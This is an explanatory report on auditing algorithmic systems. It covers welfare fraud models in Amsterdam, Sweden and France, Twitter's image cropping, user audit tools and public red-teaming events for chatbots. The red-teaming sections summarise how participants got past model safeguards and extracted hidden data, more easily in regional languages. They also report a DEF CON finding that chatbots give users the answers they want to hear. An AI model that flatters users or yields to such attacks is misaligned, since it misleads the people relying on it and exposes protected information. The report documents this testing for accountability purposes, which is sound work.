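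Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender and nationality. The designers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, but the first version had the same conflict as COMPAS. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, it flagged 44 per cent of those without Dutch nationality and 26 per cent of those with it. Yet its flags were correct more often for non-Dutch applicants (67 per cent) than for Dutch ones (60 per cent). These figures imply that, in the data, officials had judged about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applications worth investigating, compared with 47 per cent of Dutch ones. Officials' prejudices may have shaped those judgements.

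The city decided that fairness meant an equal share of each group would be wrongly investigated. This differs from an equal false positive rate because the share is of the whole group, including people who did make mistakes. The city reasoned that unjustified investigations harm people and that the groups should bear that harm equally. It then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities nearly vanished.

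The improvement did not last. In 2023 the city ran a live pilot in which the model processed nearly 1,600 applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse found that it also wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city had not checked. The model was meant to reduce investigations but led to more, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

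Accounts of the pilot differ on that last point. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation suggested that Smart Check performed better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account deserves more weight because Lighthouse published the underlying totals, which others can check.

### The welfare clients' council

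Welfare recipients had already told the city to stop. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups, first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for people on welfare since the 1970s, recalls in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that members wanted to know whether the system would help or harm them.

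In March 2022, after three meetings, the council advised the city to end the experiment. It objected to treating age as a sign of fraud and to the lack of democratic control over such systems. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the experiment. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies had approved the project.

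The council members had no model file or error rates, but they reached the city's eventual decision 20 months before the city did. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the group was too emotional ever to have agreed. He may be right, but the most important objection did not depend on the test results. An accurate and unbiased Smart Check would still have processed everyone's data to find a small number of cheats. The developers could address the complaint about age by deleting a variable, but they could have met this objection about proportionality only by giving up the project.

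Elected politicians learned of the pilot only in the month the city had planned to start it. In November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, publicly recommended ending the pilot. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it. He later explained, according to the Pulitzer Center, that other parties would "rightly" have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm. A forum in Bovens's sense is supposed to work this way, and this one did so a year and a half before the journalists published their findings in June 2025.

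Applicants still did not get a fair process, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who in the city's own tests were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024, so welfare recipients cannot use it to object to the next system.

A resident who looked for Smart Check in the national register would learn almost none of this. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the model as out of use but gives no reason. It still describes Smart Check as treating groups more equally than the existing process and as better than staff at choosing applications. The city last edited the entry in September 2025.

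### Sweden and France

Sweden has one of the world's oldest freedom of information laws, but its Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, was the least open organisation Lighthouse Reports dealt with. The agency had used machine learning since 2013 to choose people for fraud investigations. Lighthouse first asked about this in October 2021 and made dozens of requests over the next three years, nearly all of which the agency rejected. It even refused to provide figures already published in its annual reports, which the journalists had requested as an experiment. An official accidentally copied a reporter into an email that read, "let's hope we are done with him!" The journalists went to court twice.

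Lighthouse Reports' *How we tested outcome data against six different statistical fairness definitions* explains how the journalists got a dataset that Försäkringskassan had refused to give them. In 2018 ISF, which supervises the agency, had examined a model used to check parents who claim benefits while caring for sick children, and concluded that it did not provide equal treatment. Försäkringskassan rejected that conclusion and kept using machine learning to select parents for another seven years. ISF had expertise, official status and the data, but its audit changed nothing because the agency was free to disagree. However, ISF kept the dataset and gave it to the journalists.

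The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had chosen 5,082 of the cases, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random group made this an unusually good test because it showed how often claimants in general made mistakes. Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select them. Among people who had made no mistakes, it flagged women 1.7 times as often as men. Its flags were also slightly less accurate for women.

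Unequal base rates therefore could not excuse the model's treatment of women, though they might partly have excused COMPAS. The case of people with a foreign background was less clear. They were 2.4 times as likely as people with a Swedish background to be wrongly flagged, but flags against them were 1.2 times as accurate. A defender of the model could cite that accuracy, as Northpointe did for COMPAS.

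Försäkringskassan did not dispute the analysis. It argued that being wrongly selected was no disadvantage, because a human investigator always made the final decision. But Amnesty International reports that wrongly flagged people complained of delays and legal hurdles in getting their benefits.

This audit did have consequences. Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published it in November 2024, and in June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an investigation. IMY's letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cites the Lighthouse article among its reasons. The agency withdrew the model within about seven weeks. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it had done so to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it now received absence data from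 employers, which it expected to be fairly accurate. The timing suggests that the regulator's questions also mattered, though the agency's stated reasons may be genuine.

In November 2025, IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case without deciding whether the model had been lawful, because the agency no longer used it. Parents whom the model wrongly selected therefore have no ruling from IMY to support a claim. An organisation under investigation can apparently avoid an adverse ruling by switching its system off before the regulator decides.

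Other automated selection continues in Sweden. Försäkringskassan (2026) describes new "selection profiles" for finding people on sickness compensation who work more than the rules allow. Such profiles need not use machine learning, but they still determine whom the agency checks. In November 2026 IMY opened another investigation, into the employment service's use of AI to decide how to help unemployed people. Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026) reports that IMY will also examine whether jobseekers were told about this use of AI.

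France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested its fraud detection model for bias. The model scores half of France's population, according to Lighthouse's *Suspicion Machines*. By June 2025 campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against poorer and disabled people.

### The cost of an audit

These investigations needed very different amounts of time, depending mainly on how willing the agency was to cooperate.

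| System | Route to the evidence | Time and people | What happened to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Records request to the sheriff; public court and prison records | Reporters able to match records and build statistical models | Northpointe rejected the findings |
| Rotterdam | Records requests, negotiation and an accidental release | Nearly two years to get access; six named authors, ten outside reviewers, WIRED | On hold since mid-2021 |
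| Smart Check | Records request, then tests run by the city | Eight months of testing; MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw | Stopped in November 2023 |
| Swedish parental benefit | Supervisor's data, after the agency refused | Three years; two court cases, eight outside reviewers, Svenska Dagbladet | Withdrawn in summer 2025 |
| Dutch Fraud Scorecard | Records requests | Four months; the broadcaster VPRO and the newspaper NRC | Phased out nationally in 2020, but some councils kept the same calculation |

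The Fraud Scorecard was a much simpler system, which Dutch councils used to score welfare applicants on characteristics such as education, neighbourhood and gender. Auditing it took only four months, partly because a simple scorecard needs no experiments. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that some councils had continued to use identical scoring in a separate program called DPS-Matrix after the scorecard was withdrawn, so a withdrawal should not automatically count as a success.

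The more complex audits depended on a small group of experts. Chouldechova and Cynthia Liem of Delft University of Technology each reviewed both the Rotterdam and the Swedish work. A local newspaper could hardly assemble such a team for every council, and the welfare recipients these systems score certainly couldn't.

Requesting an agency's own audit, if one exists, takes far fewer resources than conducting a new one. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, used freedom of information rules to obtain a government assessment of a model that checks claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The assessment showed statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model selected. But this doesn't work with an agency like CNAF, which had no bias test to disclose.

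### The childcare benefits scandal

The largest Dutch scandal involving a welfare algorithm did not start with an audit of the algorithm. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt. The authorities chose whom to investigate partly by using a machine learning model, which the Dutch data protection authority criticised for using nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) blames unregulated algorithms for discrimination in the scandal, but Braun and colleagues note that the extent of the model's role remains unclear.

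Parents and lawyers were fighting these decisions long before outsiders knew about the model. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, saw the same treatment in case after case and realised that the tax authority had acted against a whole group. The parents' files also showed that, under the rules as officials applied them, a small mistake or a missing payment could oblige a family to repay an entire year's benefit. No test of the risk model would have detected this problem, and a perfectly unbiased model would have spread the punishment more evenly without making it less severe.

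Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed ministers for documents that parents couldn't obtain. A parliamentary committee then questioned ministers and officials under oath, and reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned the following month, having already promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each. None of the journalists' audits won such compensation for the people in their data.

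Leijten later asked about Rotterdam's welfare algorithm as well. In December 2021, four days after the Dutch programme Argos reported on it, she sent the interior minister written questions about the rules such systems must meet. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2022) shows that the minister replied in under three months. Leijten needed journalists to alert her to the issue, but she could get an answer without understanding decision trees.

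## Can users and civil society groups test AI systems themselves?

People with no technical training can find faults in AI systems that experts have missed, as long as they can use the system repeatedly and compare its outputs. They have had less success getting those faults fixed, because developers seldom have to respond to outside testers. Users discover some faults when they notice something odd and compare their experiences online. Researchers have also built tools that guide non-specialists through an audit, and several organisations hold red-teaming events, where groups probe a model for harmful behaviour.

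User testing works best on products that respond to anyone, such as chatbots and social media. It would not help a benefit applicant much. The journalists who obtained Rotterdam's model could change the gender entered for a person and score her again, but an applicant gets only one decision and cannot test whether a different gender would have changed it.

### Twitter's cropped photographs

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that when a photograph showed a light-skinned person and a dark-skinned person, the preview often left out the dark-skinned one. Twitter used a model to predict where people would look in a picture, and centred the preview on the highest-scoring point. Users posted test pictures and argued over the results. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) examined 15 such cases and coined its title phrase for this kind of investigation. Twitter had apparently tested the model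 for racial and gender bias before releasing it and found none, according to Lam, Pan and colleagues in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*.

The users were right about the bias, but their evidence was weak. A pair of photographs shows what the model did once, and another pair might show the opposite. One user therefore ran 92 trials with a standard set of faces, but with so few trials, an unbiased model could easily favour one group anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent of the time. The model favoured Black faces in this test, perhaps because the pictures had white backgrounds.

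Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), then did a much larger study, *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They put photographs of two celebrities side by side, recorded which person the model chose, and repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. The model favoured women over men and, to a smaller extent, white people over Black people. It chose white women over Black men 63.5 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Because the model always used the highest-scoring point, a tiny difference in scores could remove the same person from the preview every time anyone posted the picture.

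Users had also complained that the model cropped photographs to show women's bodies instead of their faces. In an analysis they called preliminary, Yee and colleagues looked at 100 photographs of each gender and found no more than three in each set where the crop missed the head, usually because the model had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. The researchers also argued that statistics could not settle every complaint. Some users objected to having no say in how Twitter cropped their own pictures, and making the model choose each group equally often would not have changed that. They recommended dropping this kind of cropping.

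Twitter largely stopped cropping photographs automatically in May 2021, when its phone apps began showing most single photographs in full. This was an unusually complete success for users, who found a fault, got the company to measure it and saw the feature withdrawn. It was also an easy concession, since Twitter could show whole photographs without losing much. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that other audits by users have led large companies to change or abandon algorithms and prompted lawmakers to propose new policies.

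That summer Twitter held a bias bounty, a contest with cash prizes for finding further harms in the cropping model. Security researchers have long earned similar rewards for reporting software bugs. The winner, graduate student Bogdan Kulynych, altered artificial faces step by step and found that the model was biased towards people who looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other winning entries reported that it tended to crop out older and disabled people and favoured Latin script over Arabic. Lam and colleagues note that some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning.

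The bounty showed that outsiders could find harms that Twitter's own study had not covered. But Twitter had already largely stopped using the model, so the findings could change little there. A company can also end a voluntary programme like this whenever it likes. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off the team that had run the contest.

### Guided audits

Users who find a few examples of bias have trouble persuading developers that the examples are more than exceptions. IndieLabel, a web tool built by Michelle Lam and colleagues at Stanford University, helps users find out how widespread a fault is. It tests Perspective API, Google software that publishers use to flag or reject toxic comments.

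Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains how an audit works. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". In about 30 seconds, the tool builds a model of her opinions and predicts how she would rate a much larger set of comments. She then chooses a topic, or defines one by typing words, and sees a chart of where Perspective disagrees with her. She reads the comments behind the chart, selects the ones that support her complaint, and writes a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

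The predictions use collaborative filtering, which is also used for many film recommendations. Perspective's training data include ratings from many individual people. If someone agrees with the user about the 20 comments, that person's other ratings are a reasonable guide to what the user would think of comments she has not read. The predictions can be wrong, so some apparent disagreements with Perspective will be based on opinions the user does not hold. She can catch these by reading the examples before she reports them.

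*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) tested the tool with 17 people without technical backgrounds, who found the same problems as earlier expert audits and some that experts had seldom reported. Perspective was too lenient on veiled hate and too harsh on slurs reclaimed by the groups they once targeted. The participants also disagreed with one another. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a comment used it as an insult, while others objected to any use of it. A developer can't satisfy both groups, and an average toxicity rating would hide their disagreement.

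Stanford HAI does not report that Perspective's developer changed anything in response. The public version of IndieLabel sends users' reports to the AI Vulnerability Database, run by a non-profit group that can't require developers to act on the reports.

WeAudit applies a similar approach to generative AI, which produces text or images. Users can compare a system's outputs for related requests side by side, discuss with others whether a difference is harmful, and write up the finding. The researchers designed the platform with users and AI developers, because an audit report is of little use if its recipients can't act on it. They tested it in a three-week study with users and interviewed developers. A study like this can show whether developers find the reports useful, but not that the reports lead companies to change their products.

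The latest tools use AI to help with the audit. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents suggest scenarios to test, point out possible failures, draft the user's report and combine many users' findings for the developer. This could save a lot of work. But lay auditors are valuable largely because they think of problems that experts don't, and a user who picks from suggested scenarios may test what the software would have tested anyway. The developer's staff still decide which findings deserve attention. *MonitrLLM* (2026) instead collects people's ordinary conversations with chatbots, along with their accounts of what they wanted and whether they got it, so that a community can look for patterns in its own experience.

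### Hackers and chatbots

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, spent two and a half days trying to make eight language models produce unwanted outputs. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that supplied models. The organisers included Humane Intelligence, a non-profit co-founded by Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the Twitter team that ran the bias bounty. People at a hacker conference are hardly typical of the public, although the organisers also brought in 220 community college students.

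The participants could choose how to test the models, but the organisers had decided what to look for. The event covered 21 topics, from cybersecurity to human rights. Writing as a White House official, Mislove (2023) explains in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the White House science office helped design the challenge, which was based on risks the government had already identified.

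Participants held more than 17,000 conversations with the models and made 2,702 submissions, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. The most useful finding for the public was that users can unintentionally cause errors. People often tell a chatbot about themselves and their opinions, and this can lead it to give them the answer they want to hear instead of an accurate one.

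The companies were to receive the data first, with a public report later. The organisers eventually released a dataset, but didn't label the models' responses by company. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reproduces the report's summary, adds that some companies had entered research models with little safety training, while others had entered systems with extra layers of protection. So a member of the public can't use the results to compare companies or to check whether a given company fixed its faults. There are no specific fixes in the summary. Its authors included staff of Cohere and Google, which had both supplied models, though they describe their analysis as independent.

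A second event, at DEF CON in 2024, required better evidence and offered a more definite result. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 hackers tested OLMo, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They had to show that a flaw was important, supported by evidence, and inconsistent with the model's documentation. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, participants also had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one bad answer might be typical or one in a thousand.

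The judges, mostly from the Allen Institute and a safety research organisation, awarded cash for successful reports and decided on changes to OLMo's documentation. Participants could therefore see what their work had achieved, even if it corrected only the documentation and not the model itself. However, higher standards of evidence favour people who know how to run repeated tests. An ordinary user who receives one offensive reply would struggle to meet those standards without a tool like IndieLabel.

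### Singapore and the problem of language

Most tests for bias in AI reflect American or European concerns and use English. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence set out to address this in late 2024. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an event in Singapore for 54 people from nine Asian countries, followed by an online round with 308 people from seven countries. Participants tested four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, in English and regional languages.

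The 54 participants were experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, and few knew much about AI. Some had stronger institutional ties to the field. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), Japan's six came from universities, a national research centre on language models, the government's AI safety institute and a deep learning association. The event is therefore better evidence of what people with local knowledge can find than of what the average user can.

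Participants also had some say in what to test. In two online workshops, they listed prejudices from their own countries and voted on which mattered most. The American categories they started from did not include caste, which the Indian group made its top priority. The Vietnamese group pointed out that age prejudice in Vietnam often works against the young. Even a competent list of biases compiled in California could miss both. IMDA and Humane Intelligence then chose the final five categories, leaving one open for biases specific to a country.

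The organisers told participants to write as ordinary users would, without trying to hack the models. Trained annotators accepted about 60 per cent of the responses that participants flagged, both at the event (1,335 of 2,209) and in the online round (1,887 of 3,104). Acceptance rates varied considerably between countries, partly because people disagree about what counts as harmful bias. For example, a model suggested cities in the Indian state of Bihar to a Bihari man looking for a partner. A participant flagged this as too narrow, but IMDA observes that many people in India look for partners from their own region.

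The two results that attracted the most attention were that 86 per cent of the accepted cases from the event needed only one message to the model and that 69 per cent were in regional languages. Both figures probably overstate the problem. Participants earned three points for succeeding with one message but one point for succeeding with three, which encouraged them to aim for quick successes. They may also have been better at writing revealing questions in their own languages, and some models did not officially support all the languages tested. The exercise shows that safeguards can fail in ordinary Asian-language conversations, but not how much more often they fail there than in English.

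IMDA planned to turn the data into automated tests that developers could reuse, which may be more valuable than any single finding. The report makes recommendations to developers but does not list any faults they fixed. Developers also had some influence over the exercise. AI Singapore, for instance, supplied one of the models and was the partner institution for Singapore's team, though participants did not know which model they were using.

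A second Singapore exercise tested whether AI applications would leak confidential data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 participants from 14 countries attempted seven tasks. Judging was much easier than in 2024, because a participant either extracted the hidden information or did not. One application leaked nothing for more than an hour in English but leaked its data immediately in Khmer. That is a single case, but GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* says the full report also concludes that the weakness is more pronounced in regional languages. The applications were simulations built for the event, so there was no real product to repair.

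### Opening the events to more people

In late 2024, Humane Intelligence worked with the US government's standards institute, NIST, on an online AI red-teaming exercise that any adult US resident could join. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) calls it the first such exercise open to a whole country's residents. The organisers did not name the US government partner for a later in-person exercise at a security conference, which made it hard for participants to know who would use their findings.

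Newer civil society events have been smaller. At TrustCon 2025, a conference for people who work on online safety, Humane Intelligence and a Columbia University programme ran a workshop for campaigners, academics, regulators and industry staff. The Integrity Institute's *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (2025) describes how participants role-played conversations with a "virtual therapist" and a history tutor. These are realistic uses, and a campaigner who has seen such a chatbot fail can explain the danger more convincingly than one who has only read about it. But a conference workshop mostly reaches people who already work on the subject.

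Humane Intelligence helped run DEF CON 2023, the American pilot, the first Singapore exercise and the TrustCon workshop. The public's chances to take part in organised testing have therefore depended heavily on one small non-profit and on the governments and companies willing to work with it.

### Free labour or useful evidence?

Critics suspect that companies get cheap testing and good publicity from these events while the public gets little. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and attended three public events. They ask, "Is the public an object being secured, or a resource being used?" The Eticas Foundation, a group that audits algorithms, objects that bounties and user audits shift the burden of testing onto individuals who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case. This also creates a barrier for vulnerable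 people, who may suffer most from a system's faults and have the least time to document them.

The complaint about labour fits DEF CON 2023 fairly well. Thousands of people tested commercial products, the winners received a graphics card, and the companies got the data. The White House presented the event as evidence that companies were submitting to outside scrutiny, but outsiders couldn't tell from the published data which company's model had failed. Participants chose to attend, though, and many hackers enjoy this kind of testing, so the lack of pay may not be the main problem. Volunteers might reasonably prefer a commitment from the companies to respond to their findings over a fee.

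The Singapore exercise is the best answer to the critics. Paid staff in an English-speaking office would not have thought to test for caste prejudice in Hindi or known which Thai expressions insult the rural poor. That is a reason to involve these communities, but developers could pay them, as they already pay outside evaluators to test for other risks. If developers relied on volunteers for languages with fewer wealthy customers, the people their products serve worst would be doing the work for free.

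### Permission to test and somewhere to report

Outsiders can most easily test systems that anyone can use, but even then they may need more than an ordinary account. IndieLabel, for example, relied on the individual ratings behind Perspective's training data. Government systems are harder to test, and *Beyond Bias Detection*, a study of non-experts auditing public-sector AI, notes that little is known about how they can audit AI in practice. An agency could let them run made-up applications through its scoring software, much as Amsterdam ran journalists' tests on its own computers.

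Red-teamers may have to try to get around a chatbot's safeguards, which companies' terms of service generally prohibit. At an organised event, the company has agreed to this in advance. Someone who does the same at home could lose her account and may not find out whether the company considered her a researcher or an attacker.

Campaign groups have had to stop work for similar reasons. In 2021 the German organisation AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram in which volunteers installed a browser add-on that recorded what the app showed them. AlgorithmWatch said Facebook, Instagram's owner, had threatened it with legal action. Facebook said the project broke its terms, but that the company had not intended to sue. A small organisation that can't afford to lose a lawsuit may give up before a court decides who is right.

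The legal risk is less severe in the United States than it once seemed. A federal court ruled in 2020 that researchers who break a website's terms to test for discrimination do not commit a crime under the main American anti-hacking law. But the ruling does not bind other courts, and companies can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. Because someone looking for dangerous information could pretend to be a researcher, Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet testers. They also suggested that people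 who lose their accounts could appeal. Vetting is sensible for dangerous subjects, but testing for racial bias seldom requires access to anything dangerous. Vetting would also protect academics better than users who find a fault by chance.

Users also need somewhere to send their findings. Software companies have well-established channels for reporting security bugs, but someone who discovers that a chatbot treats Khmer speakers worse may have only a feedback button. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, reporting programmes with legal protection for outsiders, and a coordinating centre that would pass reports to every developer whose model might have the same flaw. The centre would particularly help ordinary users, who can't be expected to test a dozen rival chatbots themselves.

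Security researchers also commonly give a company a deadline to fix a bug, then publish it whether or not the company has fixed it. A similar deadline for AI flaws would give outside testers some leverage, though repairing a biased model can take longer than correcting a few lines of code. Lam told Stanford HAI that users who audit a system without the developer's cooperation have to rely on public pressure. Twitter's users could apply plenty of it because anyone could see what was wrong with a cropped photograph, but a fault that appears only in statistics, or only in Khmer, is much harder to turn into a public scandal.

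## Who carries out legally required audits, and who can use the results?

New York City and the EU require some companies to get outside audits, so the public no longer has to wait for journalists or volunteers to test those companies' systems. But in both places the company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the people affected by its systems can do little with the results.

### A hiring law built around the job seeker

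New York's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. Each year the employer must hire an independent auditor and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses such a tool. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the law was meant to let job seekers learn that an employer uses AI and read the audit to judge whether the software is likely to be biased against them. If enough people then avoided employers with biased software, employers would buy fairer software.

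The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected most often. Here are invented results for a tool that decides who gets an interview:

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 400 | 112 | 28% | 0.93 |
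| Hispanic or Latino | 300 | 78 | 26% | 0.87 |
| Black | 300 | 75 | 25% | 0.83 |

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

A Black job seeker who finds the table can decide not to apply, or ask the employer to assess her another way. The employer can refuse unless another law requires it to agree, for example because she is disabled. Nobody audits the human reviewers, so she can't tell whether they would treat her better. She can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), but Local Law 144 does not let her sue. A low ratio might help her case if she brought a discrimination claim under another law.

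The table does not show a job applicant what score the tool gave her or why. It also does not show whether the tool rejected well-qualified Black applicants, because the ratio does not account for qualifications. If she is worried about her age or a disability, the audit will not help, since it is required to cover only sex and race or ethnicity.

### What the ratios leave out

Many applicants do not state their race, and the ratios omit them. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) show in *Auditing the Audits* how much this can matter. If x applicants are missing, and a group has n known applicants of whom s were selected, the group's true selection rate lies between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). Suppose 200 people in the invented example had left the question blank. The rate for Black applicants could then be anywhere from 15 per cent (75/500) to 55 per cent (275/500). With the white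 rate held at 30 per cent, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.83, so the published 0.83 is much less reassuring than it looks.

Those limits assume that all applicants whose race or sex is unknown belong to the same group, which is unlikely. Gerchick and colleagues therefore also tried assuming that these applicants resembled the others. They had collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and 83 per cent of the 116 audits were missing race or sex for some applicants. Of the ratios they could check, 70 per cent might really have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, compared with 28 per cent under the milder one.

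Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. Audits of these tools compare the share of each group scoring above the median, but an employer may interview only the top tenth. If half of white applicants and half of Black applicants scored above the median, the audit would report a perfect ratio of 1.00, even if 12 per cent of the white applicants and 6 per cent of the Black applicants reached the top tenth. The audit would not report the ratio of 0.50 at the cutoff for interviews.

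The audited data may not come from the employer. Employers using the same software can pool their data, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of it, if any, came from the company that posted the audit. Auditors can use test data when there is too little real data. In some cases the auditor had made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results had nothing to do with how the tool treats people. Employers can meet the law's requirements and still have a discriminatory tool. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) covers a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

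### Looking for the audits

A job seeker would first have to find an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices in October and November 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

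The students were trained, but they often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. Employers put the documents in website footers, in FAQs or among unrelated legal notices. Fewer than a third of the documents that students thought might be audits really were. None of those audits explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer that posts nothing may be ignoring the law or may have nothing to report. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its staff. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different obligations, and outsiders can't see how much weight either gives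 it. When Wright and colleagues wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

One of the other employers said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply. The requirement had some disciplining effect, but the company avoided an audit rather than buying fairer software, and it kept using the tools elsewhere.

The sample was limited to employers that recruit Cornell students or offer popular internships, and the students would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. But Gerchick and colleagues got a similar result from a much longer search. They spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months and found audits for roughly 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. Some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results were lost unless somebody had saved them.

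Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from what they counted. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios and found only nine of 386 below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits and found at least one such ratio in 53 per cent of them. An audit can contain more than 20 ratios when race and sex are combined, and a single low one is enough to include it in that 53 per cent. Both samples also consist of audits that employers were willing to publish. An employer with bad results has good reason to withhold them, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the fine for posting nothing, which is at most $1,500 a day for each violation.

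### An agency waiting for complaints

New York relied on complaints to identify employers that broke the law. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the DCWP's commissioner, told city councillors that the agency had received few. She also said that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had been given no new resources for the task (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

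The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the agency's work up to that month and called its enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about AI hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the DCWP. Some job seekers may therefore have tried to complain without the agency knowing. Many others could not have known they had grounds to complain, because an employer that posts no notice gives no sign that it uses a tool.

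The DCWP checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Under the law, job seekers were expected to draw conclusions from documents that the DCWP itself had not read properly. The DCWP had arranged for the city's technology office to help it assess hiring tools, but DLA Piper reports that it did not consult that office when deciding whether employers had broken the law.

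The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and its leadership has since changed. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). The Chief's October article *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine gave a speech about a week earlier on the city's strategy for regulating AI and emphasised enforcing existing laws. By November 2026 the agency had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them.

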